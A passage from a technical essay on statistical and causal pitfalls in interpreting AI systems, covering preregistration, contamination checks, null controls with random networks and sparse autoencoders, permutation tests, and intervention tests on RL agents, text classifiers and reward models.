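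Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings, 23 analyses were hacked in the review task and 44 in the diary task. With the next model, 17 of the 23 (74%) and 32 of the 44 (73%) no longer produced the false result. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered an experiment in March 2026, in which six of the seven analyses that had hacked the previous model failed on the next one, Grok 4.20.

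In the diary task, 24% of all usable analyses crossed the threshold. An analysis that had hacked one model hacked the next 27% of the time, which is hardly more often. Most of those hacks were probably luck, since a shift of three percentage points in 100 pairs is enough to cross the threshold. In the review task, only 12% of all usable analyses crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over to the next model. Some of those prompts or formats evidently biased several models in the same direction, and waiting for another model can't fully prevent that.

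The method didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects in the diary task. Someone who registered a study on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. Even when the researcher chose the most promising hack, it failed to carry over at least 60% of the time, and at least 50% of the time among models from a single company.

A dishonest researcher could secretly register many plans and report only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that all preregistration has this weakness, and that some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public. Waiting for a better model without committing to a plan isn't enough, since four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked in at least one way.

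Labeling the texts with a new model protects the labels but not the choice of concept. Suppose a researcher searches 200 concepts in a fixed set of texts and finds one that correlates with the outcome at 0.15 by chance. A new model that labels this concept accurately will find the same correlation, because the texts and outcomes haven't changed. The new model may also have trained on more recent data, which makes it more likely to have trained on the test set. Ludwig and colleagues recommend the opposite, an older model with newer texts. A researcher who can collect new texts after registering the plan can use a fixed older model and avoid both problems.

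### What to check in each setting

A simulator is the easiest case. After fixing the list of concepts, the researcher can record 400 new games, which no model can have trained on. Two checks remain:

- The new games must differ from the old ones. If both the game and the agent are deterministic, the same starting position always leads to the same episode.
- The selector must not receive test results and then revise its list, since repeated feedback can use up even a new test set.

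A fixed collection of human preferences is harder to refresh, because new judgments cost money. If the collection was public before the selector's training ended, the selector may have seen people's choices, even those in a randomly chosen test set. To check for memorization, the researcher can give the selector the first half of some entries and ask it to complete them. The researcher can also compare how well it predicts people's choices in old, public pairs and in newly collected pairs of the same kind. Much higher accuracy on the old pairs suggests memorization, but small samples can't rule it out. With 200 pairs of each kind and an accuracy of about 70%, chance alone can produce a gap of nine percentage points.

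*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published findings, makes this kind of comparison. It compares agents' results on papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, among tasks of similar difficulty. It found no strong sign of contamination, but it calls the comparison coarse because cutoff dates are approximate and the groups are small. If a few hundred new human judgments can be collected, they are a better final test than any attempt to prove that a model hasn't trained on the old ones.

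The safest assumption is that every recent model knows something about a famous benchmark. *ReplicationBench* (2025) measures this by asking models for the numerical results of astrophysics papers without letting them run anything. The models answered correctly less than 9% of the time, and GPT-5 about 2% of the time. A researcher can check concepts the same way, by asking the selector to explain the system before giving it any data and comparing that explanation with its final one. If they agree, the data may have contributed little. But a low score doesn't rule out contamination, as *ReplicationBench* notes, and a guess can be mistaken for knowledge, as Claude's guess about the boxes would have been.

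A more demanding check is to change the system so that the published answer is wrong. A language model used as the selector may well have learned from the literature that CoinRun agents tend to run right instead of seeking the coin. A researcher could train a new agent on levels with the coin in random places, confirm that it goes to the coin, and ask the selector to explain the agent's behavior. If the selector still reports a preference for running right, it is relying on the literature instead of on what the agent does.

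## What do control experiments reveal about selected features?

In a null control, researchers apply a method to a case where they know that the relationship it is meant to detect is absent. The best-known example used a dead fish. If the method still produces an explanation, a similar explanation of a real system is weak evidence.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009; *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 responded significantly to the photographs at p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster in the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average. The analysis blurs neighboring voxels together, so false positives tend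 to cluster. Either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons left no significant voxels, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

The study's message was only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons, as *Go Figure* points out, but people often cite the study as proof that fMRI is unreliable. In 2008, 25% to 40% of the fMRI studies in five journals failed to make this correction. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues also distinguish this problem from double dipping, which the correction doesn't fix.

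*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. When the random network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

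Correcting for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, since each was weak, but it can't remove a real relationship. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so if negative reviews often contain "awful", a probe can learn to predict sentiment from the network's activations. The probe would work on new reviews too, even though the network was never trained. Researchers have to compare the trained network with random ones to find out what training contributed.

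The paper proposes a test that does this. The researcher applies the same method to the real network and to B randomized copies, and counts the copies, b, that score at least as well as the original. The p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

With 100 randomized networks for each task, three probing experiments gave these results:

| What the probe reads | Network | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomized networks |
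|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, such as noun or verb | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Much better, even before the first layer | The final layers are significantly better |

BERT may still have information about sentiment, but the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training put it there, because much of it is already in the words. In the experiment on places, the randomized networks kept the trained word vectors, from which a probe could already explain about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers gave clearly more than 38%. Randomizing the word vectors as well would instead have tested whether training had any effect at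 all.

The paper sorts the ways an explanation can fail into four kinds:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher made many comparisons without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Ten yes-or-no concepts may be unable to describe a Pong agent that responds to the ball's exact speed.
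- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well. "The paddle follows the ball" and "the paddle follows the opponent's paddle" may predict the same moves.
- Estimand/claim mismatch, as when a researcher uses a probe's accuracy to show that the network computes sentiment.

Ordinary statistics addresses estimation error, and comparisons with randomized networks address much of the mismatch. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deeper problem. An explanation can pass every comparison with a randomized network and still be no better supported than a rival explanation that also passes.

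### Readable features from random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also produce convincing results from untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of features from each SAE, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted which words activated the features. In many settings, especially with larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones.

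Scores fell to near chance in another control, where a word received new random numbers each time it appeared. The readable features in random networks therefore seem to come from regularities in the text, which random layers preserve.

Replies in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepted the result but attributed it partly to the scoring. Many features in random networks respond to a single word or word fragment, and "activates on this word" is an easy description to write and check. The replies quoted a 2023 study in which the AI company Anthropic tried SAEs on a small random network, found many single-word features, and could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words in every layer, while features from trained networks became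 less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything meaningful in a trained model, not that SAEs fail to do so.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but fixed some of the SAE's weights at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on readability (0.87 against 0.90), identifying known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and making targeted changes to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The rest of each SAE still learned from data, so the comparison doesn't show that a wholly random SAE would do as well.

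Korznikov and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data they had built from 3,200 known features. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are not the ones that produced them.

Other methods and tasks do separate learned features from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in individual dimensions of a language model's activations. The same search on random versions of three models found only one feature in 600 attempts, and the words that activated it had nothing in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match corresponding entries in different collections, such as two biomedical vocabularies. Possible matches are ranked, and the score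 is 1 if the right match always comes first and lower if it ranks further down. On the biomedical tasks, learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than a random dictionary of the same size.

Whether SAE features beat a random baseline depends on the task, and readability is one of the easiest tests to pass. Suppose a selector filters features by reward, and high-reward answers to math problems usually contain the word "therefore". A feature that responds only to this word would be readable and linked to reward even if it came from a network that had never learned any math.

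### Features chosen for separating good answers from bad

The reward-informed SAE of Nagilla and colleagues is the most direct case of this kind of selection. They started with answers that models had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They kept 1,000 "good" answers with a reward of at least 2 and 1,000 "bad" ones with a reward of at most 0.5, and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these answers. They then used the silhouette score to measure how well the features separated the two groups:

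| Features | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| All 16,384 features of the reward-informed SAE | 0.005 |
| Only its features that separate the groups individually | 0.79 |
| All features of an SAE trained on ordinary text | 0.012 |
| The 50 features of that SAE that differ most between the groups | 0.02 |

The rise from 0.005 to 0.79 is a clear example of double dipping, as Nagilla and colleagues acknowledge. They kept the features that separated these 2,000 answers, compressed them into a simple map and measured the separation on the same answers. But selection alone can't explain the rise, since it barely raised the score of the SAE trained on ordinary text. None of that SAE's features passed the cutoff for individual separation. The high score also required an SAE trained on the answers, and Nagilla and colleagues interpret that score as a close fit to this one dataset.

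They then asked what distinguishes the two groups, using classifiers that had no access to the model's activations. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random good answer above a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that counted words and phrases reached 0.84 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. Another reached 0.70 using only the answer's length, whether the answer closed its reasoning block (the section set aside for working) and whether it put a final answer in a box.

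Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether an answer is complete. The 0.70 figure is uncertain, with a reported spread of ±0.20, but a simple calculation supports it. Boxed answers appear in 99% of the good group and 69% of the bad group, so the presence of a boxed answer alone gives an AUC of (1 + 0.99 − 0.69)/2 = 0.65.

The word-counting classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the words and symbols that mark a finished answer, so other differences in wording must also separate high-reward from low-reward answers. These could reflect the topic, the difficulty of the problem or the quality of the reasoning. The experiment shows that features can separate the two groups without representing good reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that completeness explains most of the separation. A more direct check would compare only answers with a boxed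 result, of which about 990 are good and 690 are bad.

The study's datasets are also small, and each result comes from a single run without error bars. Unlike the reward-informed SAE, the comparison SAE was trained on data that were not filtered by reward and were not answers to this kind of problem. An SAE trained on similar answers without a reward filter would show which difference matters, but Nagilla and colleagues left that for future work.

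### Shuffling the returns

Any selector that uses returns can have its own null control. In the example with 200 concepts and 400 episodes, it works like this:

1. Run the selector on the real data and record a score, such as the absolute correlation between its best concept and the return.
2. Shuffle the returns among the episodes, leaving the recordings and the table of concepts unchanged.
3. Run the selector again from the beginning, with the same prompt and settings, and repeat every later step, including the final test.
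4. Do this B times, with a new shuffle each time, and count the reruns, b, that score at least as well as the original.
5. Compute p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

Suppose the selector's best concept has a correlation of 0.17 with the return. If someone had chosen the concept in advance, the p-value would be about 0.0006. The researcher runs 199 shuffles, and in 23 of them the best concept reaches 0.17 or more:

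p = (1 + 23)/(1 + 199) = 24/200 = 0.12

A search through 200 concepts finds a correlation this strong about one time in eight even when no real correlation exists, so the result is weak evidence.

The formula adds 1 because the real data count as one of the 200 arrangements. If the returns are unrelated to the concepts, the real arrangement is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the simpler formula b/B produces too many false alarms. With 20 shuffles, a test that requires b/B to be at most 0.05 has a false alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none were related to the outcome, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them.

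Rerunning the selector is essential because if the researcher kept the original concept and only retested it on shuffled returns, it would almost never reach 0.17, and the p-value would usually be 1/200 = 0.005. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) gives an example with probes that predict whether a language model's answer to a medical question is correct. With shuffled labels, the average AUC across all layers was 0.488, about as good as guessing, but the best layer averaged about 0.56 and reached 0.622 in one case. Anyone who reports the best layer for the real labels should therefore compare it with the best layer after shuffling. The real probes, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77, pass this stricter comparison.

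The control can also catch unnoticed mistakes. If a researcher has split the data by state instead of by episode, concepts will still pass confirmation on supposedly fresh data after shuffling, which shows that something is wrong with the split.

Shuffling assumes that episodes are interchangeable when no concept matters, which isn't true if the agent was still learning during the recordings. Later episodes would then have higher returns, and any concept that became more common over time would beat the shuffled reruns. Shuffling only among episodes from the same stage of training avoids this. Selectors that use Q-values, such as Decision-Relevant Selection, are harder to test because neighboring states tend to have similar Q-values and similar concepts. Shuffling Q-values between individual states would destroy the similarity between neighbors as well as the relationship between concepts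 and Q-values, making the control too easy to beat.

A small p-value shows only that the selector found some relationship with the return. If an explanation names ten concepts and the score covers all ten together, one strong concept can produce a small p-value even when the other nine are irrelevant. The relationship may also have an uninteresting cause. Shuffling the rewards in Nagilla and colleagues' data would break their link with completeness as well as with reasoning, so features that detect complete answers would easily outscore the shuffled reruns. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) gives a similar warning about probes on brain recordings. Its main probe scored 0.793 with the real labels and averaged 0.502 over 100 shuffles, none of which reached 0.793, so p was 1/101 ≈ 0.0099. The paper concludes that the score depends on the labels,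 but not that it is free of other confounding factors.

### When shuffling doesn't change the list

A language model may choose the same concepts after the returns have been shuffled, because it can guess from the task description which ones should matter. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) gave language models only the names of the features and of an outcome, such as heart failure, and asked which features would best predict it. Prediction models built on GPT-4's choices often performed about as well as those built on features that standard methods had selected from the data.

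Suppose a model that knows the rules of Pong names the same five concepts with real and shuffled returns. Its choice doesn't depend on the returns, so it can't pick concepts because they happen to correlate with them by chance. The best of five fixed, unrelated concepts typically has a correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.15 for the best of 200. A correlation of 0.17 would then usually give a p-value of 0.005 or 0.01 instead of 0.12. This result is correct and is good evidence of an association, but the recordings didn't lead the model to the concept, since it would have named the same one if the returns had been random.

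To measure this, the researcher can compare the lists as well as the scores. Two random lists of five from a bank of 200 share only 0.125 concepts on average, so sharing four would be far more than chance. Language models also vary between runs, so the researcher needs several runs on the real returns for comparison:

| Lists from repeated runs on real returns | Lists from real and shuffled returns | Likely explanation |
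|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | Prior knowledge or the recordings determine the list, not the returns |
| Similar | Different | The returns shape the list, through real relationships or luck |
| Different | Different | The choice is unstable |

In Pong, a model that reads the recordings could count the points and notice that the shuffled returns are wrong. If it then ignored them, the reruns would no longer imitate the original search. Giving the model only the table of concepts avoids this problem. Also replacing the concept names with labels such as "concept 17" shows what the model can find in the data without its prior knowledge.

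Prior knowledge can also make an interpretability tool look more useful than it is. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behavior. Some agents had only the transcript, while others could also use descriptions of SAE features or one of two other tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. Without the transcript-only agents for comparison, correct predictions by the agents with tools might have looked like evidence that the tools worked. The tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers deliberately trained a hidden behavior into a model, so the result may not apply to every use.

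Shuffled returns can't show whether an explanation describes a particular agent. A language model told that the coin gives the reward in CoinRun might name the concept "the agent is at the coin", which would easily beat the shuffled reruns even if the agent had only learned to run right. A better test of this is to keep the task description and replace the agent with an untrained one. If the selector gives the same explanation for the untrained agent's recordings, the explanation probably describes the game.

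## Does a concept chosen for its link to reward drive the behavior?

Suppose a selector picks a concept using one set of episodes, and in new episodes that concept correlates with the return far more strongly than in reruns with shuffled returns. The association is real, but the agent may not use the concept. A competent agent earns its rewards in certain situations, and many features of those situations correlate with its returns whether or not it uses them.

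### What a passed test is worth

A test result multiplies the odds of a claim by the Bayes factor, also called the likelihood ratio in simple cases like this one:

odds after = odds before × Pr(pass if the policy uses the concept) / Pr(pass if it doesn't)

Suppose an association test passes 95% of concepts that the policy uses, 70% of concepts that it doesn't use but that a selector chose for their link to reward, and 5% of concepts that have no relation to the reward and were picked by someone who didn't know the objective. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real agents.

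| | Chosen for its link to reward | Picked blind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing if the policy uses it | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of passing if the policy doesn't use it | 70% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.4 | 19 |
| Probability of use after a pass, starting from 20% | 25% | 83% |

A pass barely changes the probability that the policy uses the reward-linked concept, and more data makes a pass even less informative. With 400 episodes, a concept with a true correlation of about 0.18 passes 95% of the time, and one with a correlation of about 0.125 passes 70% of the time. With 1,600 episodes, both would pass more than 99% of the time, so the likelihood ratio would be almost exactly 1.

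A failed test is more informative. It multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, which lowers a probability of 20% to about 4%. This assumes that policies rarely use concepts that don't correlate with the return on their own. An agent that jumps when exactly one of two concepts holds uses both, even though neither correlates with the return by itself.

A reward-linked concept may be more likely to matter before any test, because an agent needs information about what earns reward, so these numbers don't make blind selection better. If the starting probability is 20% for a reward-linked concept and 2% for a blind pick, a pass raises them to similar levels, 25% and 28%. Someone who starts from 20% and applies the ratio of 19 will get 83% instead of 25%, because they count the link to reward twice, first as a reason to choose the concept and then as independent evidence that the policy uses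 it.

### Rival explanations that never reach the list

A selector can compare only the concepts in its bank. If someone has already filtered the bank by reward, the concept that the agent uses may be missing because it fell just below the cutoff or duplicated a concept already on the list.

In CoinRun's training levels, "the agent is at the coin" and "the agent is at the right-hand end" are true in the same states. If Raman and colleagues' algorithm picked one, adding the other would not separate any more states, so a short list would not need it. A selector given the reward function would probably have picked the coin concept, even though the agents had learned to go right. This is an inference, since nobody ran a selector on these agents.

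The agent's value estimates could have misled a selector in another way. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent as an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value just before the wall, but the actor walked through it all 114 times it reached the wall. A selector that relied on the critic might have reported that the agent seeks the wall, which is also wrong.

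Even when a test moves the coin, an agent can appear to seek it unless its score is compared with a suitable baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the end still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference, and the agent did not turn back for coins it had passed.

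A Pong agent in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles, a concept many people wouldn't think to list, and largely ignored the ball. The agent was a SCoBot, a type of agent that makes decisions in readable stages. A program extracts the objects on the screen, fixed formulas compute relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree uses these relations to pick an action.

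This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. During random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue. When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle but left it in play, the scores of both SCoBots and ordinary deep-learning agents fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles, so they did not reveal the problem.

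A selector with access to the reward could easily have missed this too. If both heights are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.996 means that "the ball is in the upper half" and "the opponent's paddle is in the upper half" are both true or both false in about 97% of states, so the two concepts would have nearly the same link to Q-values and returns. A language model given the rules would probably have chosen the ball concept, and the explanation "the agent moves its paddle to meet the ball" would have passed any association test on ordinary games.

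### What a concept bottleneck guarantees

A defender of concept bottlenecks can reply that none of this matters if the policy receives only the selected concepts, because it then acts on them by construction. This is a real advantage, and the readable structure of SCoBots led Delfosse and colleagues to discover the agent's reliance on the opponent's paddle.

But the guarantee applies to the numbers the policy receives, which may carry more information than the concepts' names suggest. Suppose a concept predictor outputs 0.91 for "the ball is moving left" when the opponent's paddle is high and 0.97 when it is low. A reader would take both as "yes", but the policy can use the difference to locate the paddle. Researchers call this concept leakage. It is most likely when the predictor and the policy are trained together, because training then rewards the predictor for passing on any useful information.

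Rounding every score to yes or no removes the extra decimals, but a predictor can still learn to output "yes" in the wrong states, as happened with the definition of "on the ladder" in Shindo and colleagues' experiments. SCoBots are less vulnerable because they use fixed formulas for relations, and in these experiments they got the objects' positions from the game's memory. Some other designs add a channel for unnamed information, which improves performance but removes the guarantee.

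Deleting a concept from the list may not remove the information it carries. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents without computed relations such as distances, leaving only the properties of individual objects. This noticeably hurt neural-network policies in only one of nine games, because a network can compute a distance from two positions, but it hurt decision trees in six.

Correlated concepts cause a separate problem, because an agent can have access to one but rely on another. The original Pong SCoBot had access to both the ball and the opponent's paddle, so a list of its inputs would have included the ball even though the agent largely ignored the ball when choosing actions. This wasn't apparent from its score in the normal game either. It averaged 17.2 on a scale from −21 to 21, compared with 17.5 for a version that had no information about the opponent.

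That second version also shows why a bottleneck policy is weak evidence about a different agent. It plays well without any information about the opponent's paddle, while the ordinary deep-learning agents fail when the paddle is invisible. Using the second version to explain those agents would therefore give a wrong account of them, even if the account were correct for the new policy.

A successful bottleneck also doesn't show that the task requires its concepts. Two Pong policies with different information scored about the same, so a policy doesn't need the opponent's position to play well.

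### Tests that separate use from association

The most direct test changes one concept and keeps everything else the same. For an action a in state s, the effect of concept c is

Δ(s) = π(a | s, c = 1) − π(a | s, c = 0)

where π gives the probability that the policy takes the action. In a game simulator, a researcher can pause the game, move the ball and leave both paddles where they are. If the agent's choice doesn't change in any of a wide range of states, it probably isn't using the ball's position. Some concepts can't change alone, however. Moving the ball also changes its distance to the paddle, so this test can't distinguish the position from the distance.

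A test can also put two normally correlated cues in conflict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, after excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The concept "the agent is at the yellow line" would have predicted reward perfectly in training, but the test showed that color affected the agent's choice more than shape did.

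Changing the training levels can also separate the cues. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the new agents were much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere. These results help developers train better agents, but they don't show which cue an existing agent uses, because training on different levels may produce a different agent.

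Ablation removes a concept or hides it from the agent. For example, making Pong's opponent invisible lowers the agent's score, but the drop is hard to interpret on its own. The agent had never played without a visible opponent, so the unfamiliar image might have disrupted it in some other way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that such drops may reflect a poor ability to adapt. A cleaner test keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still while the ball approaches the agent, so every object looks familiar and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is missing.

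The Pong experiments by Delfosse and colleagues support the claim that the agent depends on the opponent's paddle, but they don't establish what the agent's goal is. An agent that uses the paddle to estimate the ball's height may still be trying to return the ball. Delfosse and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence when they describe the problem as a misaligned goal.

A test is most convincing when rival explanations predict different behavior before anyone runs it. In the CoinRun test with a permeable wall, an agent that seeks the wall should stop there or come back, while an agent that goes right should walk through. The agent walked through all 114 times, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 3%.

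Text is harder to control than a game. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steered a language model by increasing the activation of one SAE feature as it wrote, and studied the resulting texts. They warn that steering is "rarely 'surgical'", because it also tends to change related features. If making a comment more polite also makes it longer, readers may be responding to the length.

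A researcher could adjust for such differences using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarize each text. But a detailed embedding also encodes whether the text is polite, so no polite text has a comparable impolite one, and a less detailed embedding may not capture length. Feldman and colleagues remove the information about the intended change from the embedding before adjusting. This gave more accurate estimates in simulations where they knew the true effect.

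### Verifying shortcuts in text classifiers

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested automatically chosen features by editing texts. Its main experiment used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, a classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Classifiers can do well on such data by using shortcuts, such as guessing "contradiction" when the second sentence contains "not".

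GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as a line of code. The researchers removed faulty and duplicate patterns, then tested the remaining 172 for a link to the labels, first in 70% of the examples and then in the other 30%. They selected ten of the patterns that passed both tests.

They then tested whether two classifiers, BERT and the more heavily trained RoBERTa, depend on these patterns. GPT-4o edited sentence pairs to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checked the edits. A pattern counted as verified if removing it lowered the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Ravuru and Srivastava verified nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of the ten were:

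| Pattern | Odds ratio in the data | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT (percentage points) | Verified for BERT | Verified for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
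| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the associated label with and without the pattern. It describes the data, so it is the same for both classifiers and can't explain why a pattern affects BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed verification for both classifiers. This result is inconclusive, although Ravuru and Srivastava take it as a sign that neither classifier uses the pattern. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing two of the verified patterns did. With only 27 edited pairs, a test would detect an effect of that size about a third of the time.

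The edited pairs used for verification came from the same 5,000 examples used to choose the patterns. This overlap is less serious than ordinary double dipping because the selection used the link between patterns and labels, while the verification measured how a classifier responds to edits. A chance correlation with the labels could make a useless pattern look promising, but it wouldn't directly make the classifier respond when the pattern is removed. New sentence pairs would still be a better test, since the classifiers had trained on MNLI.

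Withholding the labels from GPT-4o also didn't guarantee that the pipeline would find something new. It found word overlap and negation, two well-known shortcuts in this kind of data, and GPT-4o had probably been trained on papers that describe them. The edits are still evidence that BERT depends on these shortcuts, regardless of where the idea came from.

A larger concern is that when several patterns occurred in the same pair, GPT-4o's edits usually removed them together, so the effect measured for one pattern may come partly from another. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the measured effect as an upper limit on each pattern's own contribution. In a human check of 50 edited pairs, 45 kept the correct label.

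The method gave a different result for sentiment. On two collections of film reviews, it selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. There were enough edited reviews to test five patterns in one collection and eight in the other, and BERT depended on none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that BERT doesn't treat these words as shortcuts. But every edit had to keep the review's sentiment, so "terrible" could be removed only if another negative expression replaced it or the rest of the review was still clearly negative. The test therefore shows that BERT doesn't need that particular word, but BERT may still rely on negative language.

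### Explaining the scores of a reward model

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to explain these scores. Given a question, two answers, and which answer scored higher, the explainer names behaviors that may have earned the higher score, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

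He et al. test each proposed behavior with two edits. Adding the behavior to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one's. They first trained the explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations on 4,825 examples, then used another 4,000 pairs to train it to prefer explanations that had passed both tests over ones that hadn't.

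For the final test, the explainer named three behaviors for each of 300 new pairs. A separate language model read one behavior at a time and judged which answer showed it more. The best results for the reward model FsfairX were:

| Test | Trained explainer | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The higher-scoring answer shows the behavior more | 91.56% | 74.56% |
| Adding the behavior raises the score | 65.33% | 45.64% |
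| Removing the behavior lowers the score | 58.55% | 43.51% |
| Both edits have the expected effect | 48.44% | 35.57% |

The first row measures association, which an explainer can easily find when it is told which answer won. The last row measures whether the reward model responds to the behavior. At least 43% of the trained explainer's behaviors were more evident in the winning answer but failed at least one edit.

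Requiring a behavior to pass both edits is still a fairly weak test, because only the direction of the score change counts. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, 25% of irrelevant behaviors would pass both. If 80% of the behaviors that matter passed, an overall pass rate of 48% would then mean that about 43% of the proposed behaviors matter, and about 70% of those that passed. Making irrelevant edits to the same answers would replace the assumed 25% with a measured figure.

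In this study, the final test used answer pairs that were not in the training data, and a different language model made the edits. But the explainer proposed each behavior after learning the scores of the two answers that were then edited, so the test supports a claim about those two answers. Testing a general claim, such as "this reward model favors bullet points", requires adding and removing bullet points in many other answers.

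He et al. provide some indirect evidence for general claims. From 50 pairs of answers, they identified six behaviors that seemed to earn undeserved reward from the model RM-Mistral-7B, including padding and an overly polished style. They then retrained the model on examples where the worse answer showed one of these behaviors. Its score on a test of resistance to such behaviors rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. Additional training alone therefore explains most of the gain, and the remaining 2.5 points are modest support for the choice of these six behaviors.

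### When causal tests mislead

An intervention can fail to reveal a concept that the system uses. Suppose a Pong agent moves up if either the ball or the opponent's paddle is above its own paddle. When both are above, the agent stops moving up only if both are lowered. When neither is above, raising either one makes it move up. A test that requires an effect in both directions, as in *RewardExplainer*, could therefore reject both concepts even though the agent uses both.

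Neural networks often contain redundant parts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part. The behavior stays the same, so the disabled part wrongly appears irrelevant.

A causal test can also make a concept appear to drive a behavior when it doesn't. Researchers sometimes test whether part of a network represents a concept by replacing that part's activations with values from another input. The new values can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use for the task, so the output changes as predicted even though the network originally produced the behavior in another way. Some causal methods also produce explanations for networks with random weights, so they need null controls as much as correlations do.

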